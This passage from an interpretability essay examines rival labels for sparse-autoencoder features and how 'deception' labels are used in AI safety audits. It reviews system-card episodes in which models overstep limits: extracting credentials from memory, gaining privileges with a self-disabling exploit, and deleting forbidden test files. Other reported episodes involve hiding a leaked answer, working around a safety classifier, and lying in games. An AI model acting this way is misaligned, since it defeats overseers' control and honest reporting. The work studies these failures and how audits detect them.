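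Some evidence used to set prior odds is weak. If "deception" is a common label on Neuronpedia, that may only be because the models that write labels tend to produce it. Evidence from another SAE is better, provided that the feature there is the same one. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* that researchers should routinely report consistency between training runs alongside reconstruction. A feature that appears in two runs, with a label that has already passed tests on disagreement inputs in one of them, would justify strong prior odds.

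These odds compare only A and B, and some probability should also go to labels that nobody has thought of.

### Explanatory virtues

Simplicity and prior probability both appear on longer lists of what makes an explanation good. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compiled such a list for mechanistic interpretability in *Evaluating Explanations*. They were motivated partly by a case in which two research groups studied the same task and gave accounts of the same model that seemed valid but contradicted each other. They call a property a virtue if it reliably indicates that an explanation is true, and they draw their virtues from four traditions in the philosophy of science.

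| Tradition | Virtues |
|---|---|
| Bayesian | Prior probability; accuracy (how probable the explanation makes the data); precision (how sharply it predicts). Accuracy and precision each have a part for single observations and a part for connections between them |
| Thomas Kuhn | Accuracy, internal consistency, wide scope, simplicity, and fruitfulness (success on data that nobody had when devising the explanation) |
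| Karl Popper and David Deutsch | Being falsifiable, and being hard to vary |
| Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim | Appeal to general laws |

For choosing between explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi give most weight to simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary. They distinguish three kinds of simplicity, which can rank explanations differently: the number of things an explanation mentions, its length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. An explanation $E$ is hard to vary if no small edit to it improves

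$$\log P(\text{data} \mid E) - k(E)$$

where $k$ measures complexity. With both terms in bits, this is the total length from MDL with the sign reversed. The difference is that MDL looks for the best explanation overall, while an explanation only has to beat its close neighbours to be hard to vary. A and B could both pass.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate methods rather than individual labels. They credit SAEs with making falsifiable predictions, doing well on new data and using one dictionary to explain every activation in a layer. But they consider SAE explanations too easy to vary. Some features help reconstruct the activations but barely affect the model's output, so their values are effectively free parameters, and researchers can enlarge the dictionary without much justification. Circuit explanations do well on causal tests, but researchers usually study each circuit on its own, with little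 attention to parts that circuits share and no general laws about which circuits a network will contain.

The list does little to decide between A and B. Both labels are consistent and falsifiable, and they are almost equally accurate. Fruitfulness would separate them, but finding out which is more fruitful means testing them on lies outside fiction, and that test would break the tie. Researchers using the framework must also decide how much each virtue counts for their purposes. The framework's claim that the virtues indicate truth rests on arguments from the philosophy of science. For feature labels, a more direct check would be to collect ties that later tests resolved and count how often those tests supported the simpler or more unified label.

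### One feature, several questions

Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher of science, argued that an explanation answers a "why" question, and that the question includes a contrast. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why Adam and not someone else, why the apple and not another fruit, or why he ate it instead of throwing it away. These questions have different answers that don't compete.

On this pragmatist view, tied labels may be good answers to different questions. A is a good answer to why the feature is active when the villain lies but not when the villain tells the truth, and B is a good answer to why it is active on the villain's lie but not on a fraudulent invoice. If the feature is also active on the invoice, the second question has a false premise and B doesn't answer it.

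Méloux and colleagues describe a milder pragmatism, in which several explanations are acceptable as long as they help people predict or control the model. One of their examples is the dispute over edits that change a model's answer through a normally dormant route. Critics said that such edits misrepresent how the model works, and defenders replied that the resulting explanations still help people predict and control its behaviour. Both sides can be right, because a developer who only wants to steer the model can use the explanation, but an auditor who wants to know what the model does without steering can't rely on it.

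Pluralists go further and accept that a subject may have several good explanations, with no single best one. Classical mechanics is a common example. For a mass $m$ on a spring of stiffness $k$, the Lagrangian version works with the position $x$ and the velocity $\dot{x}$, and the Hamiltonian version with the position and the momentum $p$:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}m\dot{x}^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2, \qquad H = \frac{p^2}{2m} + \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2$$

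The Lagrangian rule sets the rate of change of $\partial L/\partial \dot{x}$ equal to $\partial L/\partial x$, which gives $m\ddot{x} = -kx$. The Hamiltonian rules give $\dot{x} = p/m$ and $\dot{p} = -kx$, which combine to give the same equation, so no experiment on the spring could distinguish the two versions. Méloux and colleagues treat them as incompatible accounts of what exists, despite their identical predictions. Many physicists would call them two notations for one theory.

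A realist can accept all this and still insist that A and B are different. The feature is either active or inactive on the fraudulent invoice, and the two labels imply different answers, so at most one of them correctly describes when the feature is active. The mechanics example doesn't support pluralism here, because it depends on the two versions always making the same predictions.

The realist reply seems right for A and B. Pluralism fits other pairs better. For example, one label may describe what activates a feature and another what the feature does to the output, and both can be true. The hard cases are labels that disagree only in ways nobody can check. For the "hidden goal" and "deceptive role" labels, a realist would say that there is a fact about which is right, and a pragmatist would ask what difference it makes. It could make a large difference in a safety audit, which favours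 the realist even though we may be unable to find out which label is right.

### Fixing the concepts before training

Another approach is to choose the concepts before training the model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, did this with Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from Guide Labs. They built a library of 33,732 named concepts by having a language model tag millions of documents and grouping the tags. They then used an automatic annotator to mark which concepts appear in each passage of the training text.

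During training, the model has to pass its information through these concepts. Just before the output layer, its activation becomes a sum of three parts:

$$\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\hat{k}$ combines the named concepts, $\hat{u}$ combines unnamed concepts that the model forms, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. The output layer is linear, so each concept's contribution to a token's score can be calculated exactly. Every training run uses the same library, which removes one source of rival explanations.

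The concept module makes up about 4% of the model's parameters. On seven benchmarks, the base model averaged 51.6, about 10% below the average of six open models of similar size. After instruction tuning, it averaged 33.6 on six benchmarks, about a quarter below five comparable models. Training compute also contributes to these gaps, since the other base models had 2 to 16 times as much. In controlled comparisons on smaller models, Madsen and colleagues found that the concepts lowered performance slightly and that the drop did not grow with scale.

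The library leaves much undetermined. Steerling-8B has three times as many unnamed concepts as named ones, and the unnamed ones need labels just as SAE features do. Madsen and colleagues also kept the remainder $\varepsilon$ because removing it noticeably hurt performance. Named and unnamed concepts together accounted for about 88% of the contributions to the base model's token scores.

A named concept can also carry information missing from its name. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that encodes gender as well. The arithmetic would still correctly predict the effect of editing the concept, but the name would be incomplete. A language model rated how well the tokens each concept promotes matched its name, and the average rating was 3.77 out of 5.

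The tie between A and B could arise again during training. The annotations record only that a concept appears somewhere in a passage. If nearly all the passages marked "deception" are fiction, a concept that responds only to deception in fiction would satisfy the training objective almost as well as one that responds to deception in general. The fiction-only concept would officially be named A, although B would describe it better. Unlike SAE researchers, developers who build the library can address this by adding fraudulent invoices to the annotated text and training the model to treat them as deception.

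A less drastic option is to keep the ordinary language model and make the SAE more stable. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* describes small changes to the design and training of TopK SAEs that improved stability and lowered reconstruction error. This narrows the choice of features, but the features still need labels.

### When to choose

Whether to choose between labels depends on what they are for. If two labels lead to the same predictions for every input and intervention that matters for that purpose, choosing the shorter one does no harm. Someone sorting short stories by theme can call the invented feature "deception" without settling whether A or B is right.

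If the labels disagree where it matters, a researcher should choose only when one of them is probable enough for the stakes. Let $p$ be the probability of A, $h$ the harm from relying on A if it is wrong, and $c$ the cost of keeping the other possibilities open, such as extra checks. Choosing A makes sense if

$$(1 - p)\,h < c$$

The auditors should calculate $p$ from the least favourable prior that someone could reasonably defend, and should not raise $p$ because a label is short. If the harm is 100 times the cost, $p$ must exceed 99%. When A leads by three matches, $p$ is only 98% for the more sceptical of the two auditors, so they should still report a tie. A lead of four raises that auditor's $p$ to 99.6%, and both can then report A, as long as A has also matched often enough to rule out the possibility that both labels are wrong. If no further test is possible, they should report both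 labels and each auditor's prior odds.

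## Using labels such as "deception" in a safety audit

An auditor can use a feature labelled "deception" in four ways. A wrong label does little harm in some of these uses and a lot in others.

| Use | Example | What happens if the label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer | Read the transcripts on which the feature is most active | Reviewers waste some time, and notice |
| Evidence of presence | The feature was active, so the model was probably lying | The auditor accuses an honest model or misreads its motive |
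| Evidence of absence | The feature was inactive, so the model was probably honest | The auditor clears a dishonest model, and nobody checks |
| Handle for steering | Turn the feature down to make the model more honest | The model keeps lying, or something else changes |

### What an active or inactive feature is worth

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 transcripts of a model at work, none of them fiction, and the model deceives someone in 100 of them. If label A ("someone is deceiving another person") is right, the invented feature is active on 80% of the deceptive transcripts and 5% of the honest ones. If label B ("a character in a story or game hides the truth") is right, it is active on 5% of both, because lies outside fiction don't activate it. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a transcript is deceptive when the feature is inactive is, under A,

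$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.20}{0.10 \times 0.20 + 0.90 \times 0.95} = 0.023$$

The same calculation gives the other figures. The chance was 10% before the auditor looked at the feature.

| Chance that the transcript is deceptive | A is right | B is right | Even odds between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 64% | 10% | 49% |
| Feature inactive | 2.3% | 10% | 6.3% |

Under A, the feature works well as a pointer to deceptive transcripts. Reviewers read 125 flagged transcripts and find 80 deceptive ones. Under B, they read 50 and find 5, which is no better than picking transcripts at random. This wastes their time, but they will start to doubt the label because they expected nearly two in three to be deceptive and found one in ten.

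When the auditor treats an inactive feature as a sign of honesty, the error goes uncorrected because nobody reads the transcripts that the feature didn't flag. Under B, 95 of those 950 transcripts are deceptive. Reviewers could read a random 100 of the unflagged transcripts to check. They should find about two deceptive ones under A and ten under B, and finding exactly two would favour A by about 165 to 1. But this only works if reviewers can recognise the deception by reading, and auditors most want help from internal features when reviewers can't.

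Counting how often the feature is active won't settle the matter either. If the model deceives someone in a share $d$ of transcripts, the feature is active on a share $0.05 + 0.75d$ of them under A, and on 5% under B whatever $d$ is. The most reassuring result would be a rate of 5%, which under A means that the model never deceived anyone. Under B, the model could have deceived someone in every transcript and the rate would still be 5%, so the interpretation of this result depends more on the label than that of any other.

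Checking more features helps little if their labels could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose three features have labels like A, all based on the same fiction-heavy texts, so that the labels are either all right or all wrong. If the features otherwise err independently, finding all three inactive lowers the chance of deception to 0.1% under A. If A and B are equally likely, the chance is still 5.3%, and adding more such features would hardly lower it. With a single inactive feature, the auditor would have to be at least 91% sure of A for the chance of deception to fall below 3%.

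### How Anthropic chose and used labelled features

Developers now publish results from such features in system cards. In February, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 listed SAE features among its practical tools for investigating behaviour. Two months later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview described their use in much more detail.

The researchers trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. They started from a list of concepts, including deception, distress and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), and used an automated pipeline to write contrasting pairs of texts and find features that matched each concept. They added other features they had noticed while reading transcripts. Explanations can still tie when the search starts from a concept. For example, if the deceptive text in most pairs were a story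 about a liar, A and B would fit the chosen feature equally well. Anthropic illustrates the features with the texts that activate them most strongly and the words they promote, but gives no scores for its labels or for competing ones.

The pipeline flagged a training transcript if a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% for a comparison set. With many features, this rule flags many ordinary transcripts. For example, 20 independent features would flag about 18% of them. Claude therefore sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and filtered them, and people read the most concerning groups.

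Using labels as pointers to behavior worth checking has produced real finds. In one episode, a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria that would determine its score, which it eventually found. In another, the model had to delete some files, but a bug in the training scenario left it without a tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active as it made this plan. The feature's activation led reviewers to the faulty scenario, and it would have been just as useful if the feature actually responded to apologies.

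Anthropic also draws a conclusion that does depend on the label. It is concerned that training on this episode could teach the model to ignore a restriction that it internally represents as morally wrong to break. If the feature responds to apologies, its activity is not evidence that the model represented anything as wrong. A simple control would be to run the same task with a user who says that emptying the files is fine. A feature that tracks guilt should then be much less active.

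### Reading knowledge and motives from active features

In the card's longer case studies, the transcripts show what the model did. The researchers use features to infer what the model "knew" at the time, which is harder to check.

An early version of Mythos Preview lacked the credentials to sign a code change. When the user objected that it had managed this before, the model searched for credentials and finally tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. Features for security risks, unsafe code, persisting after failure and finding a "jackpot" were active. Anthropic concluded that the model represented its actions as unsafe or as crossing boundaries, but found no clear evidence that it knew they were wrong.

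The second case shows why that distinction matters. A safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model agreed that the block was right, then planned a version in which the user could add the setting later. Features labelled "policy violation" and several related to evasion and secrecy were active, although the text mentioned none of these things. Free-text explanations of the same activations described the workaround as legitimate, and Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the evasion of a check without showing that the model thought it wrong. This seems right, because "policy violation" fits both a model that regrets breaking a rule and one that merely notices there is a rule. Only the free-text explanations gave a reason to prefer one reading.

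In a third case, the model used a configuration file to gain privileges that it wasn't supposed to have, and wrote the exploit so that it would disable itself afterwards. A comment in the code gave an innocent reason, which was to keep later comparisons between files clean. Features for strategic manipulation and for concealed or deceptive actions were active as it wrote and ran this code. (In a separate case of cheating on a training task, Anthropic found thoughts about avoiding detection in free-text explanations.)

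Here the labels are used to judge whether the model was tidying up or covering up. Comparing the feature's activations on ordinary scripts that delete their own temporary files would make that judgment more reliable. If "strategic manipulation" is just as active on those scripts, it is evidence only of cleaning up. A cover-up is still more likely, since the model itself called its approach "sneaky", but that evidence comes from the transcript and doesn't depend on the feature.

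### Two ways of treating an inactive feature

Twice in the same card, the researchers had to decide what an inactive feature meant, and they decided differently.

In the first episode, the instructions barred the model from a set of database records in which it could have looked up the answer. It later ran an overly broad search while fixing an unrelated problem, and the results included the answer. It submitted that answer without disclosing the leak, and widened its confidence interval to make the result look less suspicious. No concerning features were active when it wrote the search, and Anthropic takes this to suggest that the search was an accident.

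In the second case, the model had been told not to modify test files, but it deleted one that its fix had broken. Free-text explanations mentioned grading on about a tenth of the tokens, but no SAE feature for awareness of a grader was active. This time the researchers attributed the missing signal to the SAE, which may have been too small to learn such a feature.

The two judgements are consistent because another method gave positive evidence in the second episode and none in the first. The first episode also has a partial control, since features for cheating and for holding privileged information became strongly active once the answer appeared, so they were able to respond in that transcript. But intending to peek differs from having seen the answer, and a small SAE could lack a feature for the intention just as it could lack one for graders. The accident reading is plausible mainly because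 the model was busy with something else at the time. The inactive features add a little support, about as much as the move from 10% to 6.3% in the invented audit.

### Steering can contradict the label's advice

Anthropic tried turning the "unsafe and risky code" feature up and down on the transcript in which the model hunted for credentials, and both changes reduced the hunting. From the label, a reader would expect turning the feature up to make the model more reckless and turning it down to make it more careful. With the feature turned down, the model didn't consider searching the program's memory and worked on the task by ordinary means. With the feature turned up moderately, it more often declared the task unsafe and refused to continue. In some other settings, mild amplification made the bad action more common and stronger amplification made it rarer.

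The researchers suggest that the feature represents both the idea of a risky action and a negative feeling about it, and that the feeling dominates at high strengths. They base this on the ten emotion directions closest to the feature, which are all negative, with "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged" at the top. These three each have a cosine similarity of only 0.13 with the feature. This is well above chance, because random directions in a large activation space are nearly perpendicular, but each accounts for less than 2% of the feature's squared length. The double role is a reasonable hypothesis that needs better evidence.

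In other steering experiments in the card, the researchers suppressed three directions connected with being tested or watched. As a control, they also suppressed directions unrelated to alignment, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving. Suppressing awareness of tests moderately increased misbehaviour, mostly cooperation with misuse, while suppressing the unrelated directions had smaller or no significant effects. So the increase isn't just a result of disturbing the model, but it could still come from something else that accompanies awareness of tests in the prompts used to find the directions.

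A feature that is useful for auditing one version of a model may also fail on the next. Anthropic found that the effects of individual features often changed during post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour. Most of these analyses used early versions of Mythos Preview, so an auditor of the released model would need to repeat them.

### What the later cards report

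In the summary of the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic states that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware that its reckless actions are transgressive. This is again evidence that features about rule-breaking are present. "Aware" is a strong word for that, because the blocked permissions setting showed that such features can be active when the model apparently considers its action legitimate.

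According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the November card for Claude Mythos 5.2 uses a stricter scheme. An investigator with interpretability tools goes through each transcript, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how strongly the readouts show a given state. A transcript counts only if it scores at least 6, which requires the readouts to connect the state to a concrete choice by the model. For awareness of being tested, 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts reached that level, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

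Requiring a link to a choice improves on counting active features, since a feature that is active while the model merely processes text about tests should no longer count. But the link is a judge's interpretation of readouts, and confirming it requires changing the state and checking whether the choice changes. As cheema objects, the card gives little or no estimate of how the awareness alters behaviour. The comparison between models also assumes that the tools can read all of them equally well. Better tools for the newest model would raise its share even if its awareness had stayed the same. The lowest score means only that a state does not appear in the readouts, and it may still be present in the model.

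### An audit in which the researchers knew the answer

Labels are easier to judge when someone has planted what the auditors are looking for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit known errors in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. Three found the objective using SAE features, attacks on the model's behaviour and searches of its training data. The fourth team failed to find it; they could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data.

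Here, SAE features were useful mainly for finding relevant text. A team that found a suspicious feature could read the texts that activated it and look for matching documents in the training data, so it didn't have to trust the feature's label. We can't infer from this success how often an inactive "deception" feature would have been misleading, or that SAEs were necessary. They did not reliably help in the later auditing game with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

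An independent researcher used a public replication of this model, built on Llama 3.3 70B, to look for features that distinguish concealment from confession. The dataset has 3,573 prompts, each with one response that hides the objective and one that admits it. The researcher averaged the activations over each response and compared all 65,536 features of an SAE. To allow for so many comparisons, a feature had to reach a p-value below 0.05/65,536, or about 7.6 × 10⁻⁷. The reported result is that 43 features passed and were more active on average during concealment. (One of the five listed as examples has a p-value of 4.5 × 10⁻⁶, which misses the threshold, so the count may be slightly off.)

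Three controls help to interpret the result:

- *Other data.* On a dataset about exploiting reward models, with no concealment in it, the features showed no difference.
- *Whole conversations.* The difference vanished when the averages included the prompt and earlier turns. An auditor who averaged over entire transcripts would therefore have missed it.
- *The original model.* One feature differed by 0.0168 in the trained model and hardly at all in the original Llama, so training seems to have produced the difference. Another differed by 0.0398 in the trained model and already by 0.0200 in the original.

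The texts that activate these features are more ordinary than the label "concealment" suggests. One feature responds to phrases such as "As an AI language model", and another to openings that praise the question before changing the subject. The features may be good at detecting concealment in this particular model, because it uses such phrases to avoid the question. But an honest chatbot uses the same phrases, so an auditor who applied the label to another model could mistake politeness for concealment. The researcher ran no interventions and makes no claim about what the features do. A good next test would be to measure them on honest answers written in the same evasive style.

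### Lies that left "deception" features inactive

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence against relying on such labels. It adapts a party game in which one player secretly leads the Fascists. The model receives a made-up record of earlier rounds and learns that it is the secret leader, while the other players demand to know which side it is on. If it tells the truth, it will probably lose the game. The rules forbid lying, but the incoming president can pardon anyone who lies.

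All 38 models lied at least once. That doesn't show how often they lie, since the number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30. A model that lied 10% of the time would have about a 65% chance of lying at least once in ten trials. The lies didn't depend on the political theme, since all six models tested on a version with snails and slugs also lied at least once.

DeLeeuw and colleagues then looked at labelled features in Gemma models. Only a feature about secrecy in interactions was reliably active during the lies. Four others were inactive in most examples:

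| Label | Should it be active on a lie in this game? |
|---|---|
| deception and betrayal | Yes |
| deception and manipulation | Yes |
| falsehoods in political speech | Perhaps, when the teams are political |
| misinformation in news contexts | No |

The last label would correctly predict inactivity, so it is not evidence of a failure. The first two labels are a problem for anyone who would have treated inactivity as a sign of honesty.

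Steering did no better. In Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers searched for features with labels related to deception and adjusted more than 100 of them. Even at the lowest setting, none stopped the model from claiming to be a Snail when it was the leader of the Slugs. With the same tool, adjusting a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning them. But a topic is easier to suppress, because the model can only talk about bananas by using a few particular words, whereas "I am a Snail" is a lie or the truth depending on the model's assigned role.

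DeLeeuw and colleagues offer two explanations, that the automatic labels are inaccurate or that the SAE's features don't capture whatever produces strategic lying. A third is that lying in a game differs from other lying because the rules allow bluffing, so a feature that responds to betrayal could stay inactive without its label being wrong. Two observations count against this being the full explanation. The Gemma features were also inactive on some examples of insider trading, which is not a game. A feature that fits label B should also be active here, because a player who lies in a game is still hiding the truth. The study doesn't separate the explanations any further. Researchers could do so by having a model tell the same kind of lie in a game and at work, and scoring the labels on both.

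The insider-trading results seem more encouraging at first. The researchers wrote 149 prompts that tempt a model to trade on inside information, then compared SAE activations when Llama made the trade and when it refused. They found visibly separate clusters without using any labels. The researchers suggest that overall activation patterns may help assess risk even where labelled features fail.

But the clusters separate trading from refusing, which isn't the same as separating lies from the truth. The features that differed most had labels such as "Quantity fields in structured data" and "Trade execution code patterns", and an order to buy shares contains quantities whether or not anyone is being dishonest. With about 65,000 features and 149 prompts, some large differences would also appear by chance, so the pattern needs testing on new prompts. DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings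 preliminary, which applies to the encouraging results as well as the discouraging ones.

Together, the study and the Mythos Preview cases suggest that researchers often find an interesting label among the active features once they know a model has misbehaved, but that it is much harder to name in advance a feature that will be active when the model misbehaves.

### When suppressing "deception" makes a model claim experiences

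In some studies, the conclusion depends almost entirely on the label. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) prompted models to focus on their own processing and asked whether they were conscious. In Llama 3.3 70B, suppressing features labelled as deception and role-play made the model claim to have experiences more often, and amplifying them had the opposite effect.

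If the labels are right, the result is striking because it suggests that the model's usual denials are insincere. But the features may instead promote the standard disclaimers that chatbots give about themselves. Suppressing the features would then remove a habit learned in training, and the remaining claims would be no more credible than the denials. This is plausible because in the concealment study, which used a version of the same model, one feature that looked like a marker of dishonesty responded to "As an AI language model".

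Berg and colleagues found that suppressing the features also made the model's answers more truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with common misconceptions. This fits the "deception" label, but suppressing a feature for repeating popular beliefs would have the same effect. When DeLeeuw and colleagues turned down "deception" features in Llama 3.3 70B, the model kept lying, which is evidence against the label, though they may have used different features. Anyone allowed to choose between tied labels after seeing the result can pick the flattering one, which is a good reason to set the rules for reporting labels beforehand.

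Researchers could test these readings without knowing whether the model is conscious, by suppressing the same features and asking it whether it has a body or ate breakfast this morning. If it also says yes to these questions, the features were blocking claims about itself in general, true or false. If it still says no and only its answers about experience change, the reading that it is being honest becomes more plausible, though that would need further testing.

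### Emotions or situations

A similar dispute concerns the emotion directions in the Mythos Preview card. Researchers derive these by comparing a model's activations on stories about characters who feel different emotions. Anthropic found that a "desperation" direction became more active as the model repeatedly failed at a task, and that its activation dropped when the model found a way to cheat. In separate experiments, steering towards "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and more often take destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Steering towards "frustration" and "paranoia" had the opposite effect.

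Peiris (2026) argues in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that two explanations fit these results. The emotion directions may track something that works like an emotion and drives the behaviour. Or they may track the model's representation of its situation, such as having few options left or being watched, because people describe such situations in emotional language.

The second explanation can account for both the readings and the steering. Let $s$ be the direction that represents the situation and $e$ an emotion direction, both of length one, with $\alpha = s \cdot e$. If the activation moves by $\delta$ along $s$, the emotion reading changes by

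$$(\delta s)\cdot e = \alpha\delta$$

Steering by $c$ along $e$ likewise moves the activation by $\alpha c$ along $s$. The emotion direction looks like both a sensor and a cause when $\alpha$ is large, but it doesn't respond to any change in the situation when $\alpha$ is zero.

If desperation drives cheating, it makes sense for a developer to watch for desperation and steer the model towards calm, but if the situation drives cheating, calming the model may only change its tone. Peiris points to an earlier experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which steering towards desperation and steering away from calm both increased cheating. The output stayed composed in the first case and became visibly agitated in the second. This fits the situational explanation but doesn't rule out desperation as the cause, since a state can affect what a model does without affecting how it sounds.

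Peiris also argues that the situational account explains all the results with one mechanism, whereas the emotional account needs positive emotions to cause destruction and a negative one to cause cheating. This argument is less convincing, because different emotions can have different effects, as they do in people. The situational account is also at least as flexible, since one can nearly always describe a situation in which the observed behaviour would be natural.

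The proposed tests are a better way to decide. Anthropic reports SAE features but no emotion readings for the two episodes in which the model hid what it had done, and emotion readings but no SAE features for the failed tasks. Peiris suggests applying both methods to both sets of cases. If the emotion readings stay flat during a cover-up while features for concealment are strongly active, a monitor based on emotions would miss some of the behaviour that auditors care about most. Desperation could still drive cheating on the failed tasks, but if features for cheating become active before desperation rises, desperation is unlikely to have started the process. Both tests rely on SAE labels such as "strategic manipulation", so auditors would first have to check those labels against competing explanations of the same features.

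## Reporting what the evidence leaves open

A system card that mentions a "strategic manipulation" feature normally gives only that label. Readers can't tell whether other labels fit equally well, or which conclusions would change if one of them were right. Reporting both would take a few extra lines per feature.

### An entry for the invented feature

The table shows what such an entry could look like. The number of candidates and how the researcher generated them are new details, invented like the rest of the example.

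| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Feature | One feature of one SAE; nobody has checked whether it reappears with other seeds |
| Candidates | 40 labels from two explainer models, based on top-activating and evenly sampled texts; 4 left after merging paraphrases |
| Test texts | 1,000 held-out snippets, 500 of them active; nearly all the deception is in fiction |
| Tied set (tolerance 0.01) | A, "someone is deceiving another person": 0.860. B, "a character in a story or game hides the truth": 0.858. C, "talk of secrets": 0.850. Each ± 0.022 |
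| A's lead, with 95% interval | Over B: 0.002 (−0.007 to 0.011). Over C: 0.010 (−0.014 to 0.034) |
| Dropped | D, "conversation between people": 0.700 |
| Disagreement inputs | A and B: 20 snippets, and lies outside fiction generally. A and C: 150 snippets, such as lies that nobody calls a secret |
| Tests run | Detection scoring with one judge |
| Tests not run | Real fraudulent invoices with honest controls; a second judge; ablation |
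| True under A, B and C | The feature is usually active when a character in a story lies about a secret |
| Depends on the label | Whether an inactive feature is evidence that the model was honest at work |

The intervals on A's lead are more informative than the intervals on the scores because they depend only on the disagreement inputs. With $d$ disagreement inputs among $n$ snippets, the 95% interval is roughly the lead plus or minus $1.96\sqrt{d}/n$.

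The row for tests not run is easy to leave out, but without it readers can't tell a label that passed a test on real invoices from one that was never tested on them. Publishing the snippets that every tied label gets wrong would also help. The example has at least 61 of these, and they are the best clue to an explanation that nobody has proposed.

To fill in the last two rows, the researcher checks whether each planned conclusion would follow from A alone, from B alone and from C alone. This is often quick, and further testing may be unnecessary if the conclusions that matter follow from each of the three.

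### Sets, credences, ranges and broader labels

The entry reports a set of labels without identifying the most likely one, so two auditors with very different prior odds could both sign it. But 40 labels are too many to plan an audit around, and a set that large mainly shows that the test was weak. Grouping the labels by their predictions on important cases can help. The 40 may fall into two groups, those that predict the feature is active on a lie outside fiction and those that don't.

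Credences are probabilities for each label, such as 45% for A, 40% for B, 10% for C and 5% for something nobody has proposed. An auditor can use them to calculate expected losses. Their main problem is false precision. In a tie, the numbers come almost entirely from the prior, and there is little basis for choosing 5% over 20% for the unknown explanation. In the invented audit, the two auditors who gave A odds of 4 to 1 and 1 to 4 after the same tied test would put the chance that a transcript is deceptive, given an inactive feature, at 3.9% and 8.6%. A reader who saw only one of these figures would not know how much it depended on the auditor's prior. If auditors report their prior odds and the test results separately, readers can substitute their own prior.

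An auditor who reports a range of conclusions doesn't have to assign prior probabilities to the labels. For the same transcripts, the chance of deception is 2.3% if A is right and 10% if B is right, so the auditor reports "2.3% to 10%". This is often all that a decision-maker needs. However, the most extreme labels determine both ends, so one poorly supported label can make the range much wider. Readers may also assume that the truth is probably near the middle, although here no label implies a figure of 6%.

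The last option is to report a broader label that all the rivals imply, such as "something is being concealed". If A, B or C is right, an active feature does indicate some kind of concealment, but under B the feature stays inactive in many cases of concealment. Read as an ordinary label, "something is being concealed" also predicts activity on a text about a camouflaged moth, which none of the three labels does, so it is a new, untested hypothesis. The wording "active only when something is being concealed" makes it clear that the inference runs only from activity to concealment, but it gives an auditor very little information.

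For most purposes, the feature's entry should list the explanations that predict its activations equally well, and the summary for decision-makers should give the range across them. Credences are worth adding when a decision requires them.

### When another analyst would write something else

An entry like this describes what one researcher found. Another competent researcher studying the same model might choose different settings and write a different entry. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measures how often this happens with circuits.

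The model was GPT-2 small, and the task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. To find a circuit for this task, an analyst has to choose how to rank the model's 32,491 connections, how to switch off those outside the circuit, what corrupted text to use for comparison, how to measure the circuit's performance and how well it must perform. The wording and random choice of prompts can also vary. Mahale took every option from published software and fixed the analysis plan before the main run.

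These options combined into 18,480 specifications. One of the seven ranking methods crashed every time, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of those, no circuit met the performance threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, which a fixed program turned into a short statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator. Each statement gave the layers where the circuit was concentrated (early, middle or late) and how widely it was spread (sparse, moderate or distributed), so nine statements were possible.

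Let $N$ be the number of specifications that produced a statement and $n_c$ the number that produced statement $c$. The flip rate $F$ is the probability that two randomly chosen specifications lead to different statements, and $\pi^*$ is the share that the most common statement holds:

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}, \qquad \pi^* = \frac{\max_c n_c}{N}$$

Mahale calls evidence filable at tolerance $\alpha$ if

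$$\pi^* \ge 1 - \alpha$$

A tolerance of 0.20, for example, requires at least 80% of specifications to agree on one statement.

The flip rate, the share of pairs of specifications that gave different statements, was 73.2%, out of a possible maximum of about 89% with nine statements. The most common statement, given by 41.1% of specifications, was that the behaviour was distributed and in the early layers. The second most common, given by 28.5%, was the contradictory statement that it was sparse and in the late layers. The evidence therefore failed at every tolerance Mahale considered (0.05, 0.10 and 0.20). Even a simpler statement for the public, with only two versions, differed in 39.5% of pairs.

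Standardising the analysis helped less than one might hope:

| Pairs compared | Share with different statements |
|---|---|
| All | 73.2% |
| Same random choice of prompts | 73.1% |
| Same method of switching off connections | 70.1% |
| Same performance metric | 59.4% |
| Same circuit size | 27.5% |
| Same circuit size, with size left out of the statement | 27.1% |

The last figure concerns only whether the circuit is in the early, middle or late layers, and it is still above the 20% threshold for instability that Mahale set in advance. It is also an average across circuit sizes with very different results. All the circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections led to the same statement, probably because circuits that large include most parts of the model. For sizes from 10 to 2,000 connections, the flip rate for the full statement was between 34% and 58%.

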